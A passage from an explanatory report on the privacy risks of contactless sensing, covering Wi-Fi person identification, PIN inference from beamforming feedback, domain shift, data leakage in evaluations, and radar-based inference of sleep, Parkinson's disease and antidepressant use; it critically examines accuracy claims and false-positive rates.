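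Avola and colleagues tested WhoFi on NTU-Fi, a public dataset of 14 people who each took 60 short walks, some in a T-shirt, some with a coat added, and some with a coat and a backpack. The most similar signature belonged to the right person in 95.5% of cases, compared with 77.7% when a recurrent network replaced the newer transformer design. The 95.5% is much less impressive than BFId's similar result, because guessing among 14 people would already be right 7% of the time.

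The experiment also doesn't test whether WhoFi works on people it wasn't trained on. The dataset's creators put 546 recordings in the training set and 294 in the test set. Each person has 60 recordings and 546 is not a multiple of 60, so they can't have split the data by person. They probably used 39 recordings of each person for training and 21 for testing.

Avola and colleagues call WhoFi privacy-preserving, even though the software's purpose is to recognise people. Todt and colleagues, by contrast, describe their identification system as an attack.

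### People who stand still

Wi-Fi signals can identify people even when they stand still. In *Transformer-Based Person Identification via Wi-Fi CSI Amplitude and Phase Perturbations*, Avola, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) asked six people to stand midway between two cheap Wi-Fi devices three metres apart. Each person faced six directions, for two and a half minutes each, while breathing normally. The software identified them with 99.82% accuracy from one-second stretches of CSI.

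This number is easy to misread because the training and test data came from the same recordings. The researchers used the first 105 seconds of each recording (70%) for training, the next 15 seconds (10%) for tuning and the last 30 seconds (20%) for testing. The person in the test data was therefore in the same place, facing the same way and wearing the same clothes as in the training data.

A much simpler network still reached 94.4%, even though it averaged the signal over each second and so discarded any change within that second. It must have relied mostly on the steady effect of a body standing in the signal's path. That effect depends partly on the person's size and tissue and partly on how they happened to be standing. The six people were also dissimilar, with the two women averaging 57 years old and the four men 30.

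*ARGUS* (Bhatia, Kocheta and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how accurately Wi-Fi can identify people. The researchers recorded 154 people in a small room, with the devices about a metre away. Each person was recorded for a minute in each of 17 positions and activities, 14 of them static. The researchers used 11 of each person's recordings for training, three for tuning and three for testing, so no recording appeared in more than one group. Accuracy was 78.9% from six seconds of data and 84.9% from a full minute. The right person was among the top five candidates 99.3% of the time.

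That is a strong result for people who are mostly keeping still. But when the software chose the wrong person from six seconds of data, that person's participant number was next to the correct one 62% of the time, compared with about 1.3% if the errors were random. If the numbers follow the order of recording, one explanation is that the room or the equipment changed gradually, so people recorded one after another had similar data. The software may then have identified some people partly by when they were recorded. Bhatia and colleagues say that similarities between participants could also be responsible, and recommend randomising the recording order or recording people again on other days.

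### One target among 2,000 strangers

A shop or police force can't work out from 99.5% accuracy among known people how many of its alerts would be right. BFId has no output for "stranger", so it would identify everyone who walked past as one of its 161 volunteers. A practical system needs a threshold below which it reports no match, and a low false-match rate, which is the share of strangers it mistakes for the person being sought.

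Suppose a system at a station has a false-match rate of 1% and never misses its target. In one day, 2,000 strangers and the target walk past. The system raises 20 false alerts and one correct one, so

share of alerts that are wrong = 20 ÷ (20 + 1) ≈ 95%.

About 20 of every 21 alerts are wrong, even though the system classifies 99% of strangers correctly. For half of the alerts to be right, its false-match rate would have to fall to 0.05%, or one stranger in 2,000.

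Even 1% may be optimistic. Custance and colleagues cite an open-set test of gait recognition on cheap Wi-Fi devices that had an equal error rate of 10.8%, meaning that at one setting the system wrongly accepted 10.8% of non-matching people and wrongly rejected 10.8% of matching ones. At the station, that would mean about 216 false alerts and an 11% chance of missing the target.

Bhatia and colleagues directly tested whether the software could reject strangers by leaving 31 of their 154 participants out of training. When a known person was compared with one of these strangers, the software's confidence was higher for the known person about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the system is not good enough to control access on its own.

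Repeated sightings only partly reduce false alarms, because a stranger who resembles the target by chance will keep resembling them and may trigger an alert every morning. But a system whose alerts are usually wrong can still be useful to whoever runs it. The system with a 1% false-alarm rate narrows 2,001 people to 21, few enough for an officer to check on camera. The 20 who aren't the target could be followed or stopped because of how they walk.

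A controlling partner or a landlord is in a better position to identify people at home than someone watching a busy street. If four people live in the home and visitors are rare, the person detected will usually be one of the four, so the system can reasonably choose among them. The router and the television also stay in the same place, and the system can collect new examples from the residents every day. Even in a home, though, accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiment fell to 38.9% when people took a path missing from the training data.

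### Are there easier ways?

A 2018 laboratory experiment in Todt and colleagues' list identified 100 people from Wi-Fi signals with 80% accuracy, but people in the Wi-Fi industry have long argued that this threat is exaggerated. Taj Manku, chief executive of Cognitive Systems, the sensing company reportedly behind Comcast's WiFi Motion, told Hetting (2021), in *Wi-Fi sensing*, that linking a Wi-Fi sensing signal to an identifiable person was "at this point science fiction". This was already untrue of laboratory systems, though it may have been true of his product, which he said could not determine who was moving.

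The analyst Dean Bubley made a better argument in the same article. He doubted that standardised Wi-Fi sensing would make much difference to privacy, because cameras, microphones and the unique chips in phones are all easier ways to detect individuals. Most people carry a phone, and a face is far easier to match than a series of beamforming angles.

Todt conceded to Dumé that security services and criminals have much simpler methods, such as getting hold of recordings from CCTV or video doorbells. But he said Wi-Fi networks are almost everywhere and "are invisible and raise no suspicion". A protester may avoid a street with cameras but is unlikely to avoid a café because it has a router. In their paper, Todt and colleagues add that an attacker may not have to install anything, since many household Wi-Fi devices are insecure and could be taken over remotely. They also point out that identification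 makes other kinds of sensing more harmful, because the attacker can link a record of movements or activities to a particular person.

The reply is convincing for people who are avoiding cameras and have left their phones at home. For almost everyone else, Bubley is right that easier methods exist. Cameras also have the advantage of existing photographs, which neither side mentions. The police can compare a face on CCTV with a passport photograph taken years earlier in another city, but passport offices don't record how people disturb Wi-Fi signals. To recognise someone's walk from Wi-Fi, an attacker must first have recorded that person, at present usually in the same place with the equipment in the same position.

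## Why accuracy falls in new rooms and positions

When Todt and colleagues trained BFId on one signal path and tested it on another, its accuracy fell from 99.5% to below 5%, although the volunteers walked in the same way. A difference between the conditions in training and in use is called domain shift. It can come from a new room, device position, router or person. Some of these changes reduce accuracy far more than others, so a system may work well in a new room but fail after someone moves the router by 15 cm.

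### What changes when a device moves

The formula for motion detection split the Wi-Fi channel into a static part and a moving part. To explain domain shift, it helps to split it into three:

H = H(direct) + H(surroundings) + H(body).

The direct part of the signal travels straight from the transmitter to the receiver. The second part bounces off walls and furniture, and the third includes every path that touches the person. Only the third part carries information about what the person is doing.

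Suppose that on one frequency, ignoring phase, the direct part of the signal contributes 10, the surroundings contribute 4 and a moving hand contributes between 0 and 1. The total varies between 14 and 15. In another room the surroundings might contribute 2, so the total varies between 12 and 13. The hand still changes the total by 1, so software that subtracts the average gets the same pattern in both rooms.

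Moving a device does more damage, because each path in the body part is itself a product:

body path = route from transmitter to body × effect of the body × route from body to receiver.

A new device position changes the routes, so the same movement produces a different signal. In the earlier gait example, someone walking towards a router shifts the signal's frequency by about 42 Hz if the laptop is beside the router. If the laptop is behind the walker, their distance from the laptop grows as fast as their distance from the router shrinks, so the total route length stays the same and the shift is close to zero. A model that has learned to recognise this person by a 42 Hz shift can no longer do so.

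*PINSIGHT* (Kortz, Paar and colleagues, 2026) calls these two cases background changes and encoding changes. They overlap somewhat in real rooms because some of the signal bounces off both the body and a wall, so new walls also alter the part of the signal that comes from the body.

### A robot hand and a million keystrokes

The two effects are hard to measure separately with human volunteers, because people never move exactly the same way twice. Kortz and colleagues therefore used a robot arm with an artificial hand that affects radio waves much as a human hand does. The robot typed six-digit PINs on an iPhone while a laptop collected the phone's beamforming feedback. A hand moving over the screen slightly disturbs the signal, and the researchers trained a neural network to infer the digits from the disturbance.

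The phone, robot and router stood on one wooden base, so the team could move them to another room without changing the distances between them. They used 16 room set-ups, five router positions 15 cm apart, three angles of a foil reflector and four Wi-Fi channels, which makes 960 combinations. The robot typed 180 PINs in each, a total of 1,036,800 digits. Further tests brought the number of conditions to more than a thousand.

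An attempt counted as successful if the right PIN was among the neural network's 100 most likely candidates out of a million. Random guessing would succeed 0.01% of the time. The network succeeded 88% of the time in a room missing from its training data, but only about 46% of the time with the router in a position missing from that data.

A 46% success rate would still be alarming for a device that allows 100 attempts, but the position left out of training was on the same 60 cm rail as the positions included. Larger changes lowered the success rate further. It fell to 30% when the router was two metres from the phone instead of the usual 1.5, and to 18% at three metres. The method failed when the team moved the router around the phone or turned the router on the spot. Success rates were below 10% on nine of 12 other phones, and only about 40% on a second iPhone of the same model.

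The team also mapped how strongly the feedback responded when the hand rose 2 cm at each of 1,800 points above the phone. They then moved the router and made the map again. When the router moved 1 cm, the two maps had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. The correlation fell to 0.56 at 5 cm and 0.13 at 15 cm.

These results contradict those of WiKI-Eve, a well-known attack that Hu and colleagues presented in 2023. It reportedly found the PIN within 100 guesses more than 75% of the time, even with rooms, people or phones missing from the training data. Kortz and colleagues conclude that such results overstate the real-world threat. Hu and colleagues left out only one factor at a time, so they never tested a stranger with an unfamiliar phone in an unfamiliar room. They also didn't specify where the devices stood, so nobody can tell how different the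 conditions were. Kortz and colleagues point out that two rooms can look different and still produce similar signals, so success in a new room may only mean that the test was easy.

Kortz and colleagues could not reproduce WiKI-Eve because the published code lacked the model and the training data, and its developers did not answer their questions. They built a stronger version of their own instead. Their experiment is a good test of the idea, but it doesn't prove that the original figures were wrong, and they don't claim it does.

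The robot also made the task easier than it would be with a human victim, since it typed very regularly and the software received the exact time of each keystroke, so the 88% is best read as an upper limit. The experiment does establish a gap in accuracy between a new room and a new position, which appeared with every type of model the team tried. Given that gap, the one realistic target is a keypad that stays in the same place relative to the router, such as a payment terminal in a shop.

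### New homes, devices and people

Good results in new rooms don't mean that Wi-Fi sensing will work in new homes. The robot's router and phone kept the same distance and angle relative to each other when they changed rooms. Two households will hardly ever put the router and the television in the same relative positions, so moving to a new home is, for most purposes, an encoding change.

*CSI-Bench* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most realistic datasets for testing this. It contains 461 hours of CSI recorded with 16 types of device in 26 real environments, including flats, houses and offices. Participants put the devices where they liked and could log what they were doing by tapping buttons in a spreadsheet. The recordings include interference from neighbours' movements, household appliances and rain.

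*FSTC-Encoder* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the part of CSI-Bench that covers five everyday activities. It used the weighted F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections of each activity and gives common activities more weight. If all five were equally common, random guessing would score about 20%.

| What was new in the test data | Lowest score of the nine models | Highest score |
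|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.3% | 96.8% |
| The device | 46.0% | 63.7% |
| The environment | 43.5% | 52.6% |
| The person | 42.1% | 59.9% |

Every model lost at least 30 percentage points in each of the three new conditions. Accuracy in familiar conditions was a poor guide to accuracy in new ones. The model that scored highest in familiar conditions, at 96.8%, reached only 44.5% in new environments, while the model that did best in new environments had the second-lowest score in familiar conditions. A company that chooses software by its laboratory accuracy could easily pick a model that does worse than others in new conditions.

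Other tasks in CSI-Bench look much easier. When tested in conditions similar to those in their training data, the eight models that Wang and colleagues compared detected falls with 92 to 96% accuracy and breathing with 98 to 99%. They also told people, pets, cleaning robots and fans apart at least 98% of the time. Comcast warns that its pet filter can't always tell pets from people. The difference may come partly from testing the models in homes they had been trained on data from.

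CSI-Bench is also smaller than it appears from its headline numbers. The activity tests cover only six people in six environments. The advertised 35 users may not all be human. Zhu and colleagues list 35 users for the task of telling people from pets, but *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (2025) counts 13 humans, 20 pets, a robot and a fan in that task, which also adds up to 35. The dataset has six users for identifying people, and the official test for that task changes only the device, so it doesn't measure whether software would recognise someone in another building.

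*FuseFi* (2025) points out that CSI-Bench and similar datasets use packets sent specially for measurement at a high, fixed rate, whereas normal Wi-Fi traffic is irregular. This difference matters more for an outsider, who has to use whatever the household's devices send, than for a manufacturer, which can make its own products send measurement packets.

### Training on more data

Researchers hope to reduce domain shift with foundation models, which learn from large amounts of unlabelled data before someone adapts them to a particular task. This data is easy to collect because any suitable router can record CSI all day without anyone noting who is walking or sitting.

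In *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters*, Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2025) combined 14 public datasets totalling 1.3 million samples. They hid parts of each sample and trained a model to fill in the gaps, which forces it to learn how Wi-Fi signals normally behave. They then adapted it to recognise activities, gestures and people. Compared with ordinary training on labelled data, this raised accuracy in unfamiliar conditions by 2.2 to 15.7%.

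Larger models improved accuracy only slightly. Accuracy rose steadily in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data raised it by about the same amount. If going from 100,000 samples to a million adds five points, gaining another five takes a total of ten million samples, and five more takes 100 million.

Recordings from more homes would make sensing more reliable, which favours whoever can record the most homes. *AM-FM* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 9.2 million samples from 439 days of round-the-clock recording with 20 types of device, but the samples came from only 11 homes and 26 participants. An internet provider with millions of routers could collect far more, and its recordings would be a detailed record of people's lives at home.

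The newest results show a large improvement in an unseen environment, but the model is still wrong most of the time. Wi-Fi devices report different numbers of frequencies, and earlier models pad or stretch the data to a standard size. *UniCSI Towards a Universal Wi-Fi CSI Encoder for Ubiquitous Human Sensing* (Eckhoff, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that processes the data as it is. When trained on eight labelled datasets together, UniCSI scored 32.5% on a test with 12 activities in an unseen environment. Models that padded or stretched the data scored about 7%, no better than guessing.

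Eckhoff and colleagues also checked how much UniCSI gained from learning on unlabelled data first. In three of four tests with unseen environments, it gained almost nothing or got slightly worse:

| Dataset | Without unlabelled data | With unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|
| WiMANS | 55.7% | 55.8% |
| XRF55 | 39.5% | 39.8% |
| SHARP | 58.5% | 71.1% |
| Exposing-CSI | 47.6% | 45.2% |

This suggests that more unlabelled data won't solve the problem by itself, though it doesn't refute Jiang and colleagues, who used a different model and different comparisons.

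Unlabelled data helped much more when labels were scarce. With five labelled examples of each activity, it raised UniCSI's average score across familiar and unfamiliar conditions from 17.3% to 43.7%. This may be the more important result for privacy, because someone who controls a router could label a few examples in the home, for instance by noting when a partner goes to bed, instead of relying on a model that works everywhere.

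### How careless splitting inflates accuracy

Many published accuracy figures don't show the effect of domain shift because of how researchers divide their data. Suppose a researcher cuts a one-minute recording into 60 one-second pieces and randomly puts 80% of them in the training set and 20% in the test set. The chance that both neighbours of a test piece are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so about 96% of test pieces have at least one neighbour in the training set, recorded a second earlier or later. The model can then score well by matching near-duplicates. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into training.

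Leakage can be less obvious when a researcher rescales the data or picks the most useful measurements before splitting it into training and test sets, because the test recordings then influence the training. *SoK* (Braga, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), a review of Wi-Fi biometrics, recommends repeating these steps within each training set and keeping people or recording sessions separate between training and testing. It describes leakage as a common risk in the field but doesn't estimate how many published results are affected.

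Braga and colleagues compared 16 earlier systems and criticised the field for testing only on known people and rarely in more than one environment. Reported accuracy ranged from 86 to 99.9%, but 10 of the 16 papers did not report how often the system accepted the wrong person or rejected the right one.

Even the length of the pieces can change the result. In their own experiment, Braga and colleagues identified 20 people by the hand each held 5 cm above an antenna. Their best model scored 99.5% with pieces of 50 measurements but 96.5% with pieces of 500, about a sevenfold rise in its error rate. They note that shorter pieces provide more examples to learn from. Shorter pieces may also resemble one another more.

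A train-test split can be too easy even when it avoids leakage. Wang and colleagues tested a gesture-recognition method called Wi-CBR on the public dataset Widar3.0, using stricter splits that let several conditions vary at once. Its average accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 97.2% on the official splits. On another dataset, XRF55, it fell from 66% to 40%. They also used the complete Widar3.0 dataset for the stricter test, so the new splits may not explain the whole difference on Widar3.0.

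### Which risks remain in ordinary homes

Domain shift does little to protect people from presence detection. LeakyBeam needs no training in the victim's home because it detects changes in the signal and the rhythm of breathing rather than matching a learned pattern. Moving the router may alter the strength of these signs, but a person walking around will still disturb the signal.

Sensing can also reveal coarse activity, though with more errors. A score of around 50% for five activities in an unfamiliar home is too low to prove what someone did at 15:00 on Tuesday. Over several weeks, it may still be enough to show when a household is usually active and when its routine changes. Collecting more data won't remove every mistake, since software that confuses cooking with walking in a particular kitchen will probably do so every day.

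Repeated observation in one place poses the greatest risk, because whoever controls the router can train a model on the same home they later observe. The high scores for familiar conditions are then more relevant than the low scores for new homes, although furniture, clothes and habits still change over time. Domain shift protects people much better from a stranger newly arrived outside than from a partner, a landlord or the company that runs the router.

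Other risks depend on further progress. Nobody has shown that software can learn someone's walk in one building and reliably recognise it from Wi-Fi in another, or read PINs from a phone whose owner carries it around. Recognising detailed activities is still unreliable in homes that weren't in the model's training data. Better models or much more data could change this, and the recordings companies keep today would then reveal more.

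## Measuring breathing, heartbeat and sleep without contact

Radar systems first measure the rise and fall of a person's chest, and then a model interprets that movement. Everyone's chest moves this way regardless of the furniture, so breathing measurements should carry over to new rooms better than Wi-Fi activity recognition, which may recognise cooking in one kitchen but fail in another. Breathing measurements can also reveal far more than a breathing rate, including signs of disease and medication.

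### From an echo to a sleep stage

Two recent experiments used radar at the bedside. *Using Legacy Polysomnography Data to Train a Radar System to Quantify Sleep* (Yin, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) used a device that sends short pulses and times their echoes. *The Breakthrough of Sleep* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the Sleepal AI Lamp, which contains a 60 GHz radar that sweeps its frequency. Both kinds of radar sort echoes by distance into cells, perhaps 15 cm deep, so the sleeper's chest might be in one cell and the wall in another.

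After removing the echoes that stay constant, the software has to find the sleeper. Yin and colleagues calculate a ratio for each cell:

breathing ratio = energy at 6 to 36 cycles a minute ÷ energy at all other rates.

If 80% of a cell's energy is in the breathing range, the ratio is 80 ÷ 20 = 4. A cell containing a swaying curtain might have only 20% in that range, for a ratio of 0.25. The software looks for the body in the cell with the highest ratio.

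In that cell, it follows the phase, which turns as the chest moves (as in the earlier example of one breath), and counts the full turns. A filter that passes 6 to 36 cycles a minute isolates the breathing. A second filter can isolate the pulse. The one in Pulse-Fi, a Wi-Fi system discussed below, passes 48 to 130 cycles a minute. It can let through traces of breathing that overlap with the pulse in frequency, and it blocks an athlete's resting pulse of 45 beats a minute.

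The last step is to estimate sleep stages. A sleep laboratory does this with polysomnography, an overnight recording that includes brain waves from electrodes on the head. Radar can't measure brain waves, so the model uses breathing and movement. In deep sleep, breathing is slow and regular and the body hardly moves. In REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, breathing is irregular but the body stays fairly still. A neural network labels each 30-second piece of the night as awake, light sleep, deep sleep or REM, using the surrounding pieces as context.

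Diao and colleagues also give their network the time of night, because deep sleep mostly comes early and REM sleep towards morning. This helps it classify unclear parts of the recording, but the result then partly reflects how people usually sleep. The network could therefore misclassify the sleep of someone who works nights.

Yin and colleagues had radar recordings of only 47 older adults, so they added data from 1,662 people who had worn breathing belts and wrist motion sensors in sleep laboratories. At first this lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 71.1% because the two kinds of data differed, a problem called domain shift. They then trained a second network to tell belt data from radar data, and trained the original network to make the two indistinguishable. Accuracy rose to 79.5%. A company may therefore be able to train a bedroom sensor largely on old sleep-laboratory recordings.

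The model also worked with the radar in a new position. When the researchers trained it on data from bedside radar and tested it on data from radar above the bed, it was 76.8% accurate. They don't say whether the same people were in both datasets, which would have made the test easier. Even so, the result contrasts with BFId, whose accuracy fell sharply when the antennas were moved.

### Movement, bed partners and distance

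When a sleeper turns over, the Sleepal lamp stops estimating the breathing rate and records the movement instead. Diao and colleagues recruited 1,117 participants and kept 1,022 recordings. They excluded people with severe restless legs, people who hardly slept and recordings with badly damaged signals, so their results leave out some of the hardest cases.

Two sleepers are easiest to separate when they are at different distances from the radar. A radar on the bedside table of a double bed is nearer to one person than the other. If it is at the foot of the bed, both chests may be about the same distance away, and their movements mix in the signal unless the radar has enough antennas to separate them by direction. Yin and colleagues studied people with Alzheimer's disease, some of whom slept in a bed next to their caregiver's, but did not report accuracy separately for those nights.

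The signal weakens quickly with distance because the wave spreads out on the way to the body and again on the way back. Doubling the distance cuts the returning power to roughly a sixteenth.

Accuracy also varies with the sleeper's health. In Yin and colleagues' study, it averaged 75.2% in people with more than 15 breathing interruptions an hour and 83.1% in the others. It was also lower in heavier people and those with broken sleep, but did not differ significantly between people with and without Alzheimer's disease.

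### The Sleepal lamp's 1,022 nights

Diao and colleagues compared the lamp with polysomnography recorded on the same nights. They trained the model on 762 people and tested it on 260 others, which avoids the leakage described in the previous section. It distinguished sleep from waking with 92.8% accuracy. Participants were asleep for about 77% of their time in bed, so classifying all of that time as sleep would have been about 77% accurate.

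The model correctly labelled 97% of sleep but only 81% of waking time. On an average night with 125 minutes awake, it would record about 24 of those minutes as sleep. Most of these errors happened when people lay awake without moving. Someone who lies still and awake for hours may struggle to convince others that the record is wrong.

Accuracy for the four sleep stages was 77.2%, compared with 42% for always guessing light sleep. Human experts do only somewhat better. *What Radio Waves Tell Us about Sleep* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts agreement between two technicians at about 83%, and the radio system it describes reached 80.5% accuracy on 880 people.

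These results are strong for new sleepers, but they don't yet show how well the lamp works in new homes, because Diao and colleagues tested it in sleep laboratories. They list furniture, noise and other people in the room as remaining difficulties. Most of the researchers work for the company behind the lamp.

### Heart rate from a ten-dollar chip

Wi-Fi is poorly suited to measuring a pulse, but *Pulse-Fi* (Kocheta, Bhatia and Obraczka, 2025) estimated heart rate with two Wi-Fi chips that cost $5 to $10 each. Because each chip has one antenna, the team couldn't cancel the clock error by comparing antennas, so they ignored phase and gave a small neural network only the changing signal strength at each frequency.

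They used two datasets. For the first, seven people sat between the chips in a library room for five minutes at each of three distances. Researchers in Brazil had recorded the second, in which 118 people spent a minute in each of 17 positions or activities in a 3-by-4-metre room. The table shows the average error in beats per minute.

| Length of signal | Seven people | 118 people |
|---|---|---|
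| 1 second | 1.17 | 6.10 |
| 5 seconds | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 30 seconds | 0.46 | 0.14 |

The error of half a beat after five seconds comes from the seven people in the library, although UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *WiFi signals can measure heart rate*, attributes it to the experiments with 118 people. The three-metre range also comes from those seven people. With 30 seconds of signal, the error was 0.49 at three metres and 0.43 at one metre.

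The bigger problem is how Kocheta and colleagues divided the data. They cut each recording into overlapping windows; the first might contain packets 1 to 100 and the second packets 2 to 101. They describe shuffling the data and using 64% for training, 16% for tuning and 20% for testing, but they don't mention keeping people or recordings separate across these sets.

If the researchers shuffled the windows, nearly every test window had a near-copy in the training set. The network could then score well by matching a test window to a particular minute of a particular person's data and returning the heart rate recorded then. This is quite plausible, since two of the researchers later identified people from Wi-Fi in the ARGUS experiment.

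The error of 0.14 beats is suspiciously small. The heart rates for the 118 people came from a smartwatch, and such watches usually display whole numbers. Unless the researchers averaged the watch readings, rounding would make even a perfect heart monitor differ from the watch by a quarter of a beat on average, which is more than the network's error.

Pulse-Fi may still work on new people, but the half-beat error is not evidence that it does. The difference can be large: *FuseFi*, which recognises activities from Wi-Fi, was 96.9% accurate when the same people appeared in training and testing, but only 41.6% accurate on people who were not in the training data. *Take it Personally* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions from PPG, warns of the same leakage in data from worn sensors.

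*FuseFi* also found that about two minutes of labelled recordings from a new person raised accuracy to 91.3%. If heart-rate models can adapt as easily, their poor accuracy on new people would offer little protection against someone in the same home, who could collect a few minutes of readings from a partner's watch.

*PulseFi* (2025), a longer version of the work, extends the method to breathing rate and to sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

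### From breathing to Parkinson's disease

Apnoea is the simplest condition to diagnose from a breathing signal because the signal shows the interruptions in breathing. A model used by He and colleagues counted these interruptions in radio recordings. It detected 73% of people with more than 15 interruptions an hour and correctly ruled out 95% of the others.

Parkinson's disease is a much less obvious inference from breathing. It damages parts of the brain that control breathing and can disturb sleep years before the tremor appears, but no doctor can diagnose it by watching someone breathe. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled detection and assessment of Parkinson’s disease using nocturnal breathing signals*, trained a neural network to detect it from one night of breathing. The network outputs a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as Parkinson's.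 During training, the network also had to predict the sleeper's brain waves from the breathing, which helped it find patterns related to the disease.

The dataset covered 7,671 people, 757 of whom had Parkinson's. Nearly everyone in the dataset had worn a breathing belt. The researchers tested the radio version on only 53 people, 25 with the disease and 28 without, over 2,601 nights at home or in a sleep laboratory. The radio version correctly flagged 86.2% of patients' nights (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 82.8% of healthy people's nights (its specificity).

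The published margin of error for the sensitivity is only about two percentage points, which is roughly what 1,263 independent nights would give. The real uncertainty must be larger, because these nights came from 25 patients and one person's nights resemble each other.

The best test of the idea used breathing-belt recordings of 1,920 people from the Mayo Clinic, which the researchers set aside until the model was finished. Sensitivity was 80.1% and specificity was 72.7%, worse than the earlier results but still far better than chance. The model also flagged nine of 12 men who had no diagnosis when they were recorded but had received one by a second visit about six years later. Twelve men are too few to establish that the model can predict the disease.

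There is still no established test for early Parkinson's, according to *Towards Human-AI-Robot Collaboration* (Hizeh, Chighri and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensors and robots for Parkinson's care. The review notes that a diagnosis may come 12 to 14 years after the disease begins, which explains the interest in ways to detect it sooner.

### How many positives would be false

As with the alerts at the station, the share of positive results that are wrong depends on how rare the target is. Hizeh and colleagues give a prevalence of 1 to 2% among people over 65. Suppose 10,000 people use the radio system for one night and 1% of them, or 100, have Parkinson's. Then

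correct positives = 100 × 0.862 ≈ 86

false positives = 9,900 × (1 − 0.828) ≈ 1,700.

About 95% of the positives are false. The table compares this with the result for the Mayo Clinic figures.

| Out of 10,000 people | Radio, 53 people tested | Belt, Mayo Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients detected | 86 | 80 |
| Patients missed | 14 | 20 |
| Healthy people flagged | 1,700 | 2,708 |
| Share of positives that are false | 95% | 97% |

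A positive result still raises the probability of Parkinson's from 1% to about 5%. Specificity would have to reach about 99.1% for half of the positive results to be correct.

Measuring people over more nights should improve accuracy. When Yang and colleagues took each person's median score over all their nights, the radio system classified all 53 people correctly. But a system that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes among 28 healthy people. With a 10% false positive rate, it would flag 990 of the 9,900 healthy people, and at least 91% of the positives would be false.

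The researchers intend the software for people who already have Parkinson's or are at high risk, for example because of a gene mutation, rather than for screening everyone, and a doctor would confirm the result. If a quarter of the people monitored had the disease, about 63% of positive results from one night would be correct. The software would therefore be much more useful in a specialist clinic than as an extra feature on a bedside lamp.

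### Inferring medication

The MIT laboratory behind this work has since trained a model to tell from one night's breathing whether someone takes an antidepressant (Mirzazadeh, Cadavid and colleagues, 2025, *Transformer Model Detects Antidepressant Use From a Single Night of Sleep*). Many of these drugs delay and shorten REM sleep, which changes breathing. The model first estimates the sleeper's brain waves from their breathing, then uses that estimate to detect antidepressant use.

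The researchers tested the model on recordings of more than 20,000 people, most of whom had worn belts or airflow sensors. Given a random user and a random non-user, the model scores the user higher 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 88% in the radio data, which came from 145 people at home, 42 of them users. Results varied widely by drug, from 95% for venlafaxine and 90 to 93% for common drugs such as sertraline and fluoxetine to 61% for bupropion.

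The predictive values would be lower in everyday use. For sertraline and similar drugs, 80 to 87% of positives were correct, but the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the people were users. If 100 out of 1,000 people take such a drug, and the model detects 85% of them and clears 83% of the rest, it flags 85 users and 153 non-users, so only about 36% of the positives are correct. Depression also alters sleep, and Mirzazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of the illness from those of the drug.

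Following one person over months is probably a greater threat to privacy than testing strangers for one night. The researchers plotted nightly scores for four people who started or stopped a drug or took it irregularly, and the scores changed over the following weeks. Someone with access to these scores might notice that their partner had stopped taking medication, though four examples are too few to show how often this could be detected.

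*Quantifying Itch and Its Impact on Sleep Using Machine Learning* (Ouroutzoglou, Hellerstein and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, tested a home radio device that detects scratching. The researchers monitored 20 people with chronic itch for a month and checked the results against infrared video. For scratching that lasted at least three seconds, the system detected 82.5% of the scratching time and correctly identified 99.7% of the time without scratching. But about 23% of the time it labelled as scratching was not scratching, because people scratch for so little of the night. The researchers also used the same radio signals to estimate sleep stages.

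### Who benefits from knowing

The medical case for contactless monitoring is strongest for people who can't manage other devices. A person with dementia may pull off electrodes or forget to charge a watch, but a radar on the bedside table needs no attention from them. Polysomnography costs around $3,000 a night in the United States, according to an estimate by He and colleagues, and usually covers a single night in an unfamiliar bed. Yoo and Anafi (2024), in *Can't touch this*, compare the move to continuous monitoring with the change from glimpsing the night sky occasionally to observing it all the time with telescopes.

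Continuous measurements can change treatment. *Reliable Contactless Monitoring of Heart Rate, Breathing Rate, and Breathing Disturbance*, a 2024 evaluation of these devices in older people, gives the example of cholinesterase inhibitors, dementia drugs that can slow the heart. A bedside sensor could show that a patient needs a lower dose. Monitoring antidepressant use could also prevent serious harm. Mirzazadeh and colleagues cite an American study of 2.4 million patients in which stopping the drugs early was associated with 61% higher odds of a suicide attempt.

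But these benefits depend on someone being able to act on the result. No drug can stop or reverse Parkinson's disease, so a person who bought a lamp to sleep better might be told they may have the disease and gain no treatment from knowing. Some people would still want to know so they could plan their lives or join a drug trial, but an unrequested alert takes the choice away from those who would not. With the figures above, about 19 in every 20 people alerted after one night would not have the disease.

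The harm can be greater when someone else receives the result. Mirzazadeh and colleagues point out that many patients hide missed doses out of embarrassment or fear of stigma, and they present monitoring that doesn't require the patient's active involvement as an advantage. A doctor might use the information to prevent a relapse, while a controlling relative could use it to pressure the patient. The same measurement can help or harm the patient, depending on who receives it and whether the patient agreed, although consent in care raises its own difficulties.

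Old recordings carry the same risk. The Sleep Heart Health Study, an American project on sleep and heart disease, began recording participants' breathing in 1995. Three decades later, Mirzazadeh and colleagues used its data to develop their antidepressant detector. The participants had also listed their medications, so the researchers knew which drugs each person took. A company that has only recordings of its customers' breathing could now use a similar model to guess which of them take antidepressants.

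## What microphones, inaudible sound and vibrations reveal

Sound can expose people in three ways. A microphone can listen to them, a loudspeaker can bounce inaudible tones off their bodies, and a radar or motion sensor can pick up the tiny vibrations that speech causes in objects. Listening is already routine in millions of homes. Products use inaudible tones only for simple tasks such as detecting that someone is in the room, and recovering speech from vibrations is still a laboratory technique with a short range.

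### From wake word to recording

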